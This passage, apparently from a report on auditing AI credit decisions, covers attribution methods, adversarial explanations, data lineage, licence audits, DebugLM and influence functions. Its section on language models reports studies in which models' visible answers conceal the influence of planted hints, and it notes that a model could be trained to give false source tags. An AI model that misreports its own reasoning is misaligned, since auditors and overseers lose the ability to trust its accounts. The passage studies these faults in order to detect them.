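| 42% (refused applicant) | 560 | 560 |
| 44% | 550 | 570 |

The shares must add up to the whole difference, so the debt ratio gets −100 in both models. Paying down a little debt would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B, but nobody could tell which effect it would have from the figure of −100.

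Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same thing can happen in models with many features. Suppose an auditor uses only the attribution to decide whether a small rise in a feature would raise the score. Let p be the probability that the auditor is right when it would, and q the probability that they are right when it would not, each for the model that is hardest to judge. Then, for every possible way of reading the attribution,

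p + q ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so the attribution is no better than the coin.

The theorem requires features with a range of values and a type of model flexible enough to respond differently to a feature in different parts of its range. Most neural networks qualify, but a scorecard that adds up points does not, and SHAP works well on it. The theorem also covers the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable for a lender's real model. The researchers therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, one of them about credit approval. They tested whether attributions could predict which way a small change in a feature would move the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other methods that use only the model's behaviour near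 the applicant sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

In the FinRegLab and Stanford tests, SHAP clearly beat LIME on complex credit models, which seems to contradict this finding. But those tests measured whether SHAP could find four important features among 652, and the researchers could then change each feature by a large amount. SHAP may be good at identifying features that distinguish an applicant from other people but poor at showing what happens if the applicant's debt ratio falls by two points.

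Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a simpler approach, which is to run the model on many altered files. To check whether a single feature affects the output, the auditor tries n random values within a distance δ of the applicant's own value. If the output can't change faster than a rate L, the probability of detecting a feature that can move the output by at least ε is

1 − (1 − 2ε / (L × δ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs detect such a feature 92% of the time. For ten features that change together, the researchers estimate that roughly 20,000 runs are needed, which a computer can do quickly for an ordinary credit model. The lender's model violates the assumption about L because its score jumps from 560 to 620 when the debt ratio falls to 40%. However, an auditor who knows about the cut-off can test both sides of it.

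Correlated features also limit what an auditor can verify. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful to the model, stay the same after retraining, and avoid ties all at once. If income and the debt ratio carry nearly the same information, one training run may rely mainly on income and the next, with a different random seed, on the debt ratio, so a faithful ranking has to flip. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging over at least 25 retrained models could reduce the flips to below 1%, but it meant reporting some features as tied.

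Averaging over 25 models suits a developer better than the refused applicant, because the lender used only one of them and the other 24 had no part in the refusal. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that a single group of correlated features is enough to make ordinary attributions fail, and proposes attributing predictions to groups of features instead of single ones.

### When the firm and the reader want different things

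The results so far assume that the firm is trying to explain its model honestly. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) drops that assumption.

Bordt and colleagues begin with the lender's incentives. An applicant may use an explanation to challenge a refusal, so the lender benefits from an explanation that nobody can contest. But when a lender turns away a good borrower because of somebody else's missed payments, it loses money, and both sides want the file corrected. Bordt and colleagues accept that post hoc explanations are useful where people share a goal, as in debugging or scientific research. A lender that suspects its model discriminates, however, has little reason to volunteer the evidence, even though a regulator especially needs it in such a case.

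They next argue that an explanation must be true to build deserved trust or help someone contest a decision. A false one might help an applicant by luck, if it made them angry enough to request their file and they found the mix-up there, but no law could sensibly depend on that.

The central premise is that a complicated model has no single true reason for its decision. On the German credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. Fewer than half of a typical person's counterfactuals for one model also worked for another model that had reached the same decision. An auditor can still check whether a statement such as "Without the missed payments, you would have scored 630" is true of the lender's model, even if many other explanations are also true. But a lender with 100 true statements to choose from can leave out the one that would have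 helped the applicant.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that a firm can choose the explanation that suits it, and outsiders will struggle to show that the choice was wrong. The firm can make its explanations look acceptable even when its model is not. A regulator could respond by prescribing one method, with fixed settings and a fixed reference group, for all lenders. The rule would be a little arbitrary, as accounting standards are, but it would stop lenders from choosing a method case by case. Lenders would still choose the model, and two equally accurate models can produce quite different explanations for the same person.

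An examiner has to be able to run the model on test cases to check whether the explanations have anything to do with it. Bordt and colleagues argue that the explanations are then redundant, because the examiner can look for discrimination directly. This is persuasive if the lender offers its explanations as proof, but less so if the examiner only wants help deciding which of 652 features to look at first. The argument also doesn't help the applicant, who can't run the model and has only the lender's letter.

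### Checking explanations without running the model

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) examines how much an auditor can do without running the model. The auditor receives a random sample of past applicants, the model's decision on each and the firm's explanation of each decision. A consumer group that pooled its members' refusal letters would have similar material, as would an applicant who received the comparison scores that the Vienna expert wanted for CK.

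In this framework, an explanation consists of a region around the applicant and a simple rule that should hold inside it. The explanation for the refused loan might be "the model refuses people with a debt ratio of 41% to 45% and one to three missed payments". An explanation is bad if its rule gives the wrong decision for more than a chosen share of the people in the region. The auditor wants to estimate how many of the firm's explanations are bad.

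To check the explanation, the auditor needs other people from the same region, because the refused applicant's own file isn't enough. If the region contains 1% of all applicants, a sample of 1,000 will include about ten of them. If it contains one applicant in a million, the sample will probably include none, and the auditor couldn't tell whether the lender had made the rule up. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases needed is roughly proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the share of applicants in the smallest region. With far fewer cases, any auditing method will fail on some models at least a third of the time. With enough cases, the auditor can split the sample in two and check the explanations from one half against the decisions in the other.

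The region an explanation covers usually shrinks as the number of features grows. If a region includes half of all applicants on each feature, and the features are unrelated, it contains one applicant in 1,024 with ten features and about one in a million with twenty. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a worse example, in which the data lie on three nested spheres and the model gives the middle sphere a different decision from the other two. Any explanation that draws a straight boundary within a ball around a point on the outer sphere is either wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in that ball or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. That limit is one case in 19,683 with ten features and about one in 1.2 billion with twenty.

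Real borrowers' data doesn't lie on a sphere, and many credit features are correlated, so a lender's regions could contain far more people than this. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that audits can work on tabular data with few features. Their framework also leaves out Shapley values, which don't come with a region. An explanation that passes their test may still mislead people in ways the test doesn't measure.

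### Explanations that save an auditor work

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) reaches a much more encouraging result. Its auditor tests whether a particular feature ever affects the decision, for example whether a postcode is standing in for race. The auditor can send the firm the details of any invented applicant and receives a decision and an explanation.

If the model is a weighted sum with a threshold, one counterfactual explanation is enough for an auditor to tell whether the model uses a feature. For example, suppose a model deducts 3 points for each unit of debt and 4 for each missed payment, and ignores the postcode. For an applicant 25 points short of approval, the smallest change that closes the gap, measured in a straight line, is 3 units less debt and 4 fewer missed payments, because 3 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 25. Each feature changes in proportion to its weight, so if the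 postcode stays the same, its weight must be zero. Without explanations, the auditor would need more queries as the number of features grew.

The same reasoning fails on the refused loan, because that model is not a weighted sum. The closest counterfactual might lower the debt ratio from 42% to 40% and leave the missed payments unchanged. An auditor who assumed a weighted sum would conclude that missed payments never matter, even though removing them would also have led to approval.

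Yadav and colleagues also tested decision trees, which reach a decision through a series of simple questions. The explanation is the path through the tree, so it is part of the model's calculation. On a dataset of credit card defaults, their auditor needed an average of 17 queries to discover that a tree nine levels deep used the customer's sex. Testing random pairs of customers who differed only in sex took 176 queries. For a tree 15 levels deep, the auditor needed 54 queries and random testing took 905.

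The two papers don't contradict each other, because they give their auditors very different powers:

| | Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg | Yadav and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the auditor sees | A random sample of real cases | Any case the auditor invents |
| The firm's honesty | Explanations may be false | Decisions and explanations are true |
| What the auditor knows about the model | Nothing | Its type, such as a weighted sum |
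| Question | Do the explanations match the model? | Does this feature ever affect the decision? |
| Cases needed | More as the regions shrink | One, for a weighted sum with counterfactuals |

The ability to invent cases would help the auditor even if the firm's explanations were false. The auditor could invent applicants in the lender's region and count how often the rule fails for them. About 740 applicants are enough to estimate the failure rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, however small the region is, according to a standard formula that Yadav and colleagues use. The invented applicants would have to resemble the real ones in that region.

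Yadav and colleagues nevertheless advise against relying on explanations of this kind from a firm that may be lying, because testing the model directly can take fewer queries than verifying the explanations. An auditor can easily check that the change given in a counterfactual explanation reverses the decision, but it may be very hard to prove that no smaller change would. If the firm answers every query with a model other than the one it uses for real decisions, the auditor can't detect this from the queries alone. An auditor who already has some of the real decisions could include those applicants among the queries and look for mismatches. Yadav and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could hold the model and answer the queries instead.

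### Language models that state their own reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a lender that used one to assess applications would get an explanation without running a separate method. The text often sounds sensible. Researchers test whether it is faithful by checking whether it mentions what changed the answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning that nobody had deliberately provoked, and reports cases in which models used plainly illogical steps without acknowledging them. The researchers then asked the models, in separate conversations, to judge their own work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found an illogical step in all 13 questions where people had confirmed one, but it also flagged 40 of the other 56. The researchers interpreted such results as a sign that the strongest models knew they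 were making errors, though Claude's perfect score on the 13 is weak evidence of this because it flagged so many of the others.

Planting a hint gives a cleaner test. *CRoS* (2026), which proposes a way to train models to reason more faithfully, starts with questions that a model answers correctly and adds a hint pointing to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint almost certainly caused the change. The score is the share of these cases where the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence.

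Results from 2026 suggest that an auditor's ability to verify an explanation depends heavily on which text the auditor reads. Reasoning models produce a "thinking" text before their visible answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced one of 12 open-weight models. In 55.4% of cases, only the thinking text acknowledged the hint. In 11.8%, neither text did. A lender that stored only the visible answer would have no record of the hint's influence in about two-thirds of these cases. The gap between the two texts varies greatly by model. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its thinking texts and 0.0% of its answers, while DeepSeek-R1 did so in 95.5% and 72.5%.

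The percentages also depend on the grader. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three automatic graders to the same 10,276 thinking texts. A keyword search rated 74.4% of them faithful, a keyword search combined with a language model 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 69.7%. The highest and lowest figures differ by about 1,300 texts. One model ranked first under the combined grader and seventh under Claude. *Lie to Me* found that rankings were stable across its two graders, so the choice of grader may not always matter this much. Still, a vendor's claim that its model is "83% faithful" means little unless the vendor names the grader.

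*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a test closer to lending than those that use planted hints, which real loan files don't contain. Language models approve or reject 2,500 synthetic loan applications, and the test looks for factors that have a statistically significant effect on the decisions but do not appear in the models' reasoning. An auditor could use this design to look for discrimination without guessing which words a biased model would write.

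In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) judge an explanation by whether it helps predict how the model will respond to an edited prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The researchers suspected that the names "max" and "min" caused the error. When they changed the names to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts.

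To test a model's explanation that it refused a loan because of missed payments, the auditor would run the model 30 times on the original file and 30 times with the missed payments deleted. If it refused 27 times with them and 26 times without them, they were probably not the reason. If changing the postcode then cut the refusals to five, the postcode would be a much better explanation, and possibly an unlawful reason to refuse the loan.

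Karvonen and colleagues also tested three tools that read a model's internal activity. None of them helped another AI system predict the effect of an edit better than it could from the conversation alone. Training a model on the measured results of such edits did improve its predictions about itself, but a second model trained on the same results predicted the first model's behaviour just as well. The researchers tested this on only two small models, and earlier studies had mixed results. Still, the finding gives regulators little reason to assume that a model's account of its own decision draws on knowledge that outsiders lack.

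## Data lineage: which data a prediction and its model came from

Data lineage is the recorded history of where data came from, how people and programs changed it, and which models and decisions used it. A faithful explanation of the refused loan gives the missed payments as a reason, but it doesn't cover where the data on those payments came from. A decision record covers one application, and lineage connects that record to the credit agency's files and to the data used to build the model.

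Data lineage records which data was used, but not how much each item affected a prediction. If a model was trained on 80,000 past loans, its lineage lists all of them, although thousands may have made no difference to a particular applicant's score. Training data attribution estimates which loans mattered. An auditor can check a lineage entry against stored files and logs, whereas two attribution methods may give different estimates for the same loan.

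### The loan as a chain of entities and activities

*PROV-DM* (2013), a data model from the web standards body W3C, provides a widely used vocabulary for such histories. It has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a dataset or a score. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or generates entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity.

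Two chains of data led to the refused loan. One runs from a bank's report to the applicant's features, and the other runs from past loans to the model trained on them. The chains join when the model uses the features to score the applicant.

| Activity | Entities it used | Entity it generated | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | A bank's report of missed payments; the applicant's surname and postcode | The applicant's credit file | Credit agency, with matching program 2.4 |
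| Data preparation | The credit file; the application form | The features "high debt ratio" and "missed payments" | Lender, with code 3.1 |
| Labelling | 80,000 past loans with the borrowers' credit files; the definition of a bad loan | Training dataset, version 12 | Provider |
| Training | Dataset version 12; the training settings | Scoring model 7.2 | Provider |
| Scoring | The two features; model 7.2 | The score of 560 | Lender |

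PROV stores each connection as a named link. "Used" connects the scoring to model 7.2, and "was generated by" connects the score to the scoring. Another link, "acted on behalf of", can show that the provider trained the model for the lender, which may help a regulator work out which company is accountable for the labels.

PROV also has a link for derivation, where one entity affected the making of another. W3C warns that use does not prove derivation. A painter may mix a colour and never put it on the canvas, so the painting does not derive from that paint. PROV does not specify how to establish a derivation. If dataset version 12 contained the borrowers' phone numbers and the model gave them no weight, the training still used them. The lineage should include them because a data protection authority may ask about them whether or not they affected a score.

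PROV defines an entity as a thing with some fixed aspects, so a corrected credit file is a new entity, a revision of the old one. If the agency overwrites the old file, an auditor who follows the links back from the score of 560 will find a file with no missed payments and nothing else that explains the score.

### Tracing the score back to its sources

To trace an output backward, an auditor identifies the activity that generated it and the data that activity used, then does the same for that data. The scoring used the feature "missed payments", which the data-preparation code took from the credit file. To go further back, the auditor needs the agency's links, which lead to matching program 2.4 and then to the bank's original report, where the date of birth is different. The auditor now knows that the entry is wrong and which program put it there.

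The other chain leads from the score to model 7.2, then to dataset version 12 and its labelling. Suppose the dataset contains 500 borrowers with both a high debt ratio and missed payments, and the provider labelled 400 of them as defaulters. If repayment records show that 150 of the 400 eventually repaid in full, the lender's suspicion about the labels was right.

### Tracing the fault forward

A forward trace is a search for everything that used a faulty source. Suppose matching program 2.4 has run for four years and supplied this lender with 200,000 credit files. The lender compares dates of birth and finds 900 files that contain somebody else's missed payments. Of these, 240 led to refusals, which the lender should reopen first.

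The fault also reached the model's training data. Of the 900 people, 150 got their loans anyway, long enough ago for their files to be in dataset version 12. The strangers' payments in those files were therefore used to train model 7.2, which has since scored 60,000 applicants. All 60,000 scores are downstream of the fault, including those of people whose own files are accurate. But the 150 records are less than 0.2% of the training data and may not have changed any decisions. The forward trace shows which scores the fault could have affected, and the lender would have to retrain the model or estimate the records' influence to learn how many it did affect.

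A forward trace can also reveal models that nobody was investigating. If the provider reused dataset version 12 for a model that sets credit card limits, that model's data includes the same 150 records.

A missing link does more harm to a forward trace, from a dataset to the models trained on it, than to a backward one, because it is harder to notice. An auditor tracing backward can see when a dataset has no recorded source. But if a developer copied dataset version 12 to a laptop and trained another model without recording it, a forward trace omits that model, and the list of affected models looks complete. The auditor should therefore compare the list with a separate model inventory, such as the one US bank supervisors recommend.

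Outside lending, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, assembled 232,270 chains that each run from a public dataset through a model to an application. The datasets and models are on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, and the applications are on GitHub. Tracing forward from ImageNet-1K, a well-known image collection, they reached 243 models and 1,709 applications. Tracing backward from the popular language model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, they found 21 declared training datasets, nine of which had no stated licence.

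Those 1,709 applications are a minimum, because only 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face declare any training data, and so most of the links needed for a forward trace don't exist. Some declared links are also unusable. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) started with 12,514 different dataset names from models' metadata. Many names were incomplete, and the researchers could match only 10,193 to a dataset on the site.

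### What standard documents record, and in how much detail

Firms without such links may still have documents about their data and models. A datasheet describes one dataset, and a model card describes one model. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a system's components. Jewitt and colleagues mention two formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, that software companies already use for ordinary programs and that now cover AI.

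In the EU, providers of general-purpose models can use the Model Documentation Form, part of a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, to inform authorities and the firms that build on their models. Providers must also publish a summary of their models' training content.

| Document | What it covers | Usual level of detail |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Why and how somebody made the dataset, its contents, processing, uses, distribution and upkeep | The whole dataset |
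| Model card | Performance, limitations and ethical concerns; on Hugging Face, it can also list training datasets | The model, and names of datasets |
| AI bill of materials | Components, their origins and their licences | Each dataset or model |
| EU Model Documentation Form | Types of data source, how the provider obtained and selected the data, and how much there is | Categories of source |
| EU training-content summary | Main datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data | Large datasets and web domains |

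Neither EU document would cover the lender's scoring model, because it has only one purpose. The technical documentation that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems would describe that model's training data instead. But if the lender bought a language model to summarise files for its loan officers, the provider of that model would have to publish a summary of its training data.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires the provider to name large public datasets and list the web domains that make up the top 10% by amount of scraped content. Smaller companies list the top 5%, or 1,000 domains. The provider reports the size of its text, image or other data using one of three very broad ranges, and doesn't have to reveal the mix of sources or identify individual works. It needs to list private datasets obtained from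 third parties only if their use is publicly known, and can describe the rest in general terms. A blogger whose site is not on the list can ask whether the provider scraped it. The Commission recommends that the provider answer, but doesn't require it to.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched exhaustively for these public summaries and found five by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. The duty to publish them had applied to new models since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until August 2026, and older models have until August 2027. There may be many more summaries by now.

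A summary of sources, even a complete and accurate one, doesn't provide information about individual records. Suppose the datasheet for dataset version 12 correctly states that the dataset contains 80,000 loans, with credit files from one agency and labels based on a 90-day rule. One of the 900 people whose credit files include a stranger's payments then asks whether the provider used their file to train the model. The person can't find out from the datasheet, because it describes the 80,000 loans only as a group.

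To show which data a model was trained on, the provider needs an index with an entry for each loan, recording an identifier, the version of the credit file and the matching run that produced it. At 100 bytes per entry, the index for 80,000 loans would take up 8 megabytes. For a language model trained on ten billion web pages, it would take up a terabyte, which would cost little to store for a company that can afford to train such a model. It is harder to keep the identifiers attached while programs clean, merge and deduplicate the data.

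### Missing and wrong licences

A dataset's licence sets the terms on which others may use it. It should be one of the easiest facts to preserve, because it often consists of a few words and applies to the whole dataset. The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of AI researchers and legal experts, has tested how well people preserve licence information when they copy and repackage data.

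*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the group's first audit, which covered 1,858 text datasets that developers use to fine-tune language models. The group compared the licences shown on three popular sites with those it found by searching papers, repositories and websites by hand.

| Site | No licence stated | Same category as the researchers found | Category too permissive |
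|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 43% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 35% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 54% | 16% |

The hand search reduced the share with no known licence to about 30%. The researchers classed 432 of the datasets as limited to non-commercial or academic use, and Hugging Face listed 122 of those as available for commercial use. The researchers suspect that contributors often confused the licence for a project's code with the licence for its data.

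The second audit went a step further back, to the sources of each dataset. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) covered 3,916 datasets, about half of them from the first audit. Only 25% of the text datasets had a non-commercial licence, but 99.8% of the text was in datasets with at least one source that restricted commercial use. Many of these restrictions come from the terms of OpenAI and other companies whose models had generated some of the data. For speech and video, the main source was YouTube, whose terms prohibit outsiders from crawling it.

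| Data | Share whose licence conflicts with the terms of its sources |
|---|---|
| Text, by amount | 79% |
| Speech, by hours | 55% |
| Video, by hours | 65% |

The 99.8% figure probably exaggerates the problem, since one restricted source is enough for a whole dataset to be counted. Longpre and colleagues also acknowledge that it is an open legal question whether such terms bind a developer who never agreed to them. But whatever the courts decide, the audits are good evidence about record-keeping, because they show that people lost or changed a short, standard label as they passed data on. A note that "defaulted" includes borrowers who later repaid is longer and has no standard field, so it would probably be lost or changed more often. Lineage is also hard to reconstruct afterwards. Even specialists who searched by hand found no licence for almost a third of the datasets in the first audit.

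### DebugLM: training a model to name its sources

Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, tried to build the link between outputs and data into the model itself. They give every training dataset a tag and train a language model on each example in two forms. One is the ordinary question and answer. The other has a special debug marker before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. Training minimises

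error on the answer + β × error on the answer and tag, given the debug marker

where β sets how much weight the tagging gets. Afterwards, a developer who puts the marker in front of a question gets an answer followed by a tag. Ordinary users see only the answer.

A third kind of example teaches the model to suppress a source. These examples also put a tag before the question. If the tag matches the dataset the question came from, the correct response is a refusal. Otherwise, it is the normal answer. A developer who finds a problem with one dataset can then block the behaviour associated with it without retraining.

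The researchers tested the method on two models with about 8 billion parameters each, using five datasets on subjects such as medical advice, common misconceptions and invented authors. For comparison, they trained a smaller model to guess the dataset from the finished answer alone.

| Measure | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct dataset, DebugLM | 95.89% | 95.68% |
| Correct dataset, separate model | 97.95% | 98.57% |
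| MMLU, a general knowledge test, before DebugLM training | 58.57% | 70.10% |
| MMLU after DebugLM training | 52.11% | 68.70% |

With suppression, the models refused nearly all questions from the chosen dataset and almost none from the others. Qwen lost a little general knowledge and Llama lost a considerable amount, though some of the loss may come from the additional training rather than the tags.

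The tracing results are weaker than they look. The separate model, which had no access to DebugLM's internals or training history, identified the dataset slightly more often than DebugLM did. DebugLM did much better than text-matching methods when the answers were single letters, but it also had the question, while those methods had only the letter. Mo and colleagues nevertheless take this result as proof that DebugLM had learned a real link between knowledge and source.

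A tag also counts as correct if it matches the dataset that the test question came from, which may not be where the model learned the answer. WMDP, one of the five datasets, consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Qwen answered 77.10% of them correctly before the researchers trained it on WMDP and 78.19% afterwards, so it had probably learned most of what it needed from its original developer's training data. DebugLM still gave the WMDP tag every time. It could not have identified the earlier data, which had no tags.

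A DebugLM tag is therefore a prediction. The model generates it the same way as the rest of its text, so the tag can change with the settings. In a test with questions that drew on two sources, the researchers ran Llama ten times on each question and counted a success if both correct tags appeared at least once. The success rate was 99.60% at the usual level of randomness and 82.06% with almost none. In a lineage record of the same training, separate software would make an entry when it loaded each dataset, and the entries would stay the same each time an auditor read them.

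The tags could still save an investigator time. Suppose the lender's summarising model keeps leaving out dates of birth, and its tags point to a set of old case notes from one branch. An auditor could check the training log to confirm that the provider had used those notes, then read them before any other data. The lender could suppress that source in the meantime, but the notes' influence would remain in the model and could show again as soon as somebody removed the block. None of this is possible for a model trained without tags, and nobody has tested the method with millions of overlapping sources. Mo and colleagues also warn that somebody could deliberately train a model to give false tags, so a regulator shouldn't accept a tag from the firm under investigation unless the training log supports it.

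## Training data attribution: estimating which examples shaped an output

Training data attribution estimates how the refused applicant's score of 560 would differ if the model had never seen a particular past loan. Data lineage can't show this. The most direct method is leave-one-out retraining, in which the provider removes one of the 80,000 loans behind model 7.2, retrains the model on the rest, scores the same applicant and compares the two scores. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (2026) treats the faster methods as approximations to this one.

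If each training run took a minute, testing all 80,000 loans would take one computer about eight weeks. One run per loan also isn't enough, because retraining on the same data with a different random seed gives slightly different scores. *LoRIF* (2026) ran a leave-one-out check on GPT-2 small, an old and modest language model. It tested 50 of 1,024 text sequences and repeated everything with 50 seeds, which took 2,550 training runs. Testing all 1,024 sequences would have taken 51,250.

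A lender that already suspects 150 particular loans can retrain the model a few times without them instead of using attribution. Attribution is for cases where nobody knows which examples to suspect, or where even one retraining costs too much.

### Deriving the influence function

Influence functions come from 1970s statistics. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them into modern machine learning. They estimate the effect of removing a training example by calculating how the trained model would change if that example's weight were reduced very slightly, then extrapolating linearly to complete removal.

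Write θ for the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers), L(z, θ) for the loss on example z, and n for the number of examples. Training finds the parameters with the lowest average loss. At that lowest point the slope is zero:

average of ∇L(zᵢ, θ) over all n examples = 0

∇L is the gradient, a list of how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases.

Now give example z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises the average loss plus ε × L(z, θ). The lowest point moves by some small amount Δ, and the slope must be zero there too. Close to the old lowest point, the slope of the average loss is roughly H × Δ. H is the Hessian, a table of how fast each slope changes as each parameter moves. This gives

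H × Δ + ε × ∇L(z) ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −ε × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n:

Δ ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

That is the change in the parameters. To get the change in the loss on a test case, multiply it by the test case's own gradient:

change in test loss after removing z ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(test) · H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If the total is positive, removing z would make the prediction worse, and if it is negative, removing z would make the prediction better.

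The gradient of the loss on z measures how strongly that example pushes the trained model's parameters to change. A loan that the model already predicts well has a gradient near zero, and removing it changes little. A wrongly labelled loan often has a large gradient, because the model's prediction disagrees with the label. The inverse Hessian measures how far the parameters move in response. A parameter constrained by thousands of other loans barely moves, but one that depends on a few unusual loans can move a lot. The test gradient shows which parameter changes affect the prediction for this applicant.

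Nobody knows whether the refused applicant would have repaid, so the lender can't calculate a test loss, but it can use the score instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, explains that the same derivation works for any quantity that changes smoothly with the parameters. It doesn't work for ordinary decision trees, where predictions change in jumps, so a lender that uses XGBoost would need to adapt the method or simply retrain the model.

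### Ten loans worked by hand

For example, a model with a single parameter θ might predict the same default rate for everybody. Its training data are ten loans, four marked as defaults (1) and six as repaid (0). With a loss of ½ × (θ − label)², the best θ is the average label, 0.40. At that θ, the gradient for a loan marked as a default is 0.40 − 1 = −0.60, and the Hessian is 1.

Suppose one of the four defaults is a mistake. The estimated effect of removing it is (1/10) × 1 × (−0.60) = −0.06, which gives a predicted rate of 0.34. Retraining without it gives three defaults among nine loans, or 0.333. For a new borrower who goes on to repay, the test gradient is 0.40, so the estimated change in test loss is (1/10) × 0.40 × (−0.60) = −0.024, compared with a true change of −0.0244.

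The estimate gets worse as more of the defaults go:

| Defaults removed | Rate by the estimate | Rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.34 | 0.333 |
| Two | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Three | 0.22 | 0.143 |
| Four | 0.16 | 0 |

The formula uses the Hessian of all ten loans even after some are removed. The rate changes more when fewer loans remain, so the true change is 10/9 of the estimate when one loan is removed and 10/6 when four are. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) examines a correction called a Newton step, which recalculates the Hessian for the remaining data. The correction is exact for a squared loss like this one, but it requires inverting a new Hessian for every group.

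A single unusual record causes the same problem. In linear regression, the true change in the parameters is 1/(1 − h) times the estimate, where h is the record's leverage, a measure of how unusual its features are. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) includes the algebra behind this factor. Each of the ten loans above has a leverage of 1/10, so the factor is 10/9. For a loan with a leverage of 0.5, the true effect would be double the estimate.

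Koh and colleagues tested the estimates using logistic regression on five real datasets. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training examples and chosen to try to make the approximation fail. The predicted effects were often much too small, but they ranked the groups in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 (1 would be a perfect match). The researchers also constructed cases where this agreement breaks down. With a simple credit model, the lender could reasonably use influence estimates to decide which group of loans to investigate first, but it should retrain the model before telling a regulator what the score would have been.

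### Removing a wrong label or correcting it

Of the 500 past borrowers with both a high debt ratio and missed payments, the provider marked 400 as defaulters, 150 of them wrongly. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model predicts the group's recorded default rate, 80%, for such borrowers.

Removing one of the 150 loans lowers the prediction by about 0.04 percentage points, so no single loan looks important. Removing all 150 lowers it to 71.4%, compared with an estimated 74%. Correcting the 150 labels instead lowers it to 50%, because correction also restores the 150 repayments that removal leaves out.

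Koh and Liang derived a version of the formula for changed examples, which uses the gradient of the changed example minus that of the original. The estimated effect of correcting the labels in this group is −0.2 percentage points per loan and −30 points for all 150, exactly what retraining gives. A provider that considers only the effect of removing these loans would badly underestimate the damage done by the incorrect labels.

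The provider also can't simply send the applicant a list of influential loans. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* warns that influence scores can themselves expose private information. A high score for a named person's loan reveals that the person borrowed from this lender, and perhaps that they fell behind on payments.

### What each method counts as influence

The Hessian of a model with a million parameters has a trillion entries, and language models have billions of parameters. The main families of methods avoid computing the full Hessian in different ways, and as a result they measure different things.

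| Method | What counts as influence |
|---|---|
| Datamodels | The average difference in output between models trained with and without the example |
| EK-FAC influence functions | The trained model's estimated response to a small change in the example's weight |
| TRAK | The same kind of response, in a simplified, linear copy of the model |
| TracIn (gradient tracing) | How much training steps on the example reduced the test loss |
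| OLMoTrace (text matching) | The same words appearing in the output and the training data |

To build a datamodel, researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, then fit a weighted sum that predicts the output based on which examples were present. Each weight is one example's influence. This method is the closest to real retraining and requires the most computation.

According to Barez and colleagues, the original influence function performs poorly on neural networks, partly because training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum. The modern version replaces the Hessian with the related Gauss–Newton matrix and adds a small constant so that the result can always be inverted. It therefore estimates something slightly different, namely how the model would change if the example counted a little more while the model stayed close to its present parameters and predictions.

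K-FAC makes the calculation practical by treating each layer of the network separately and splitting its matrix into two small ones. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this requires storing 2 million numbers instead of a trillion. EK-FAC adds a correction to K-FAC. TRAK also uses gradients, but compresses them at random into much shorter lists and averages the results over several trained models.

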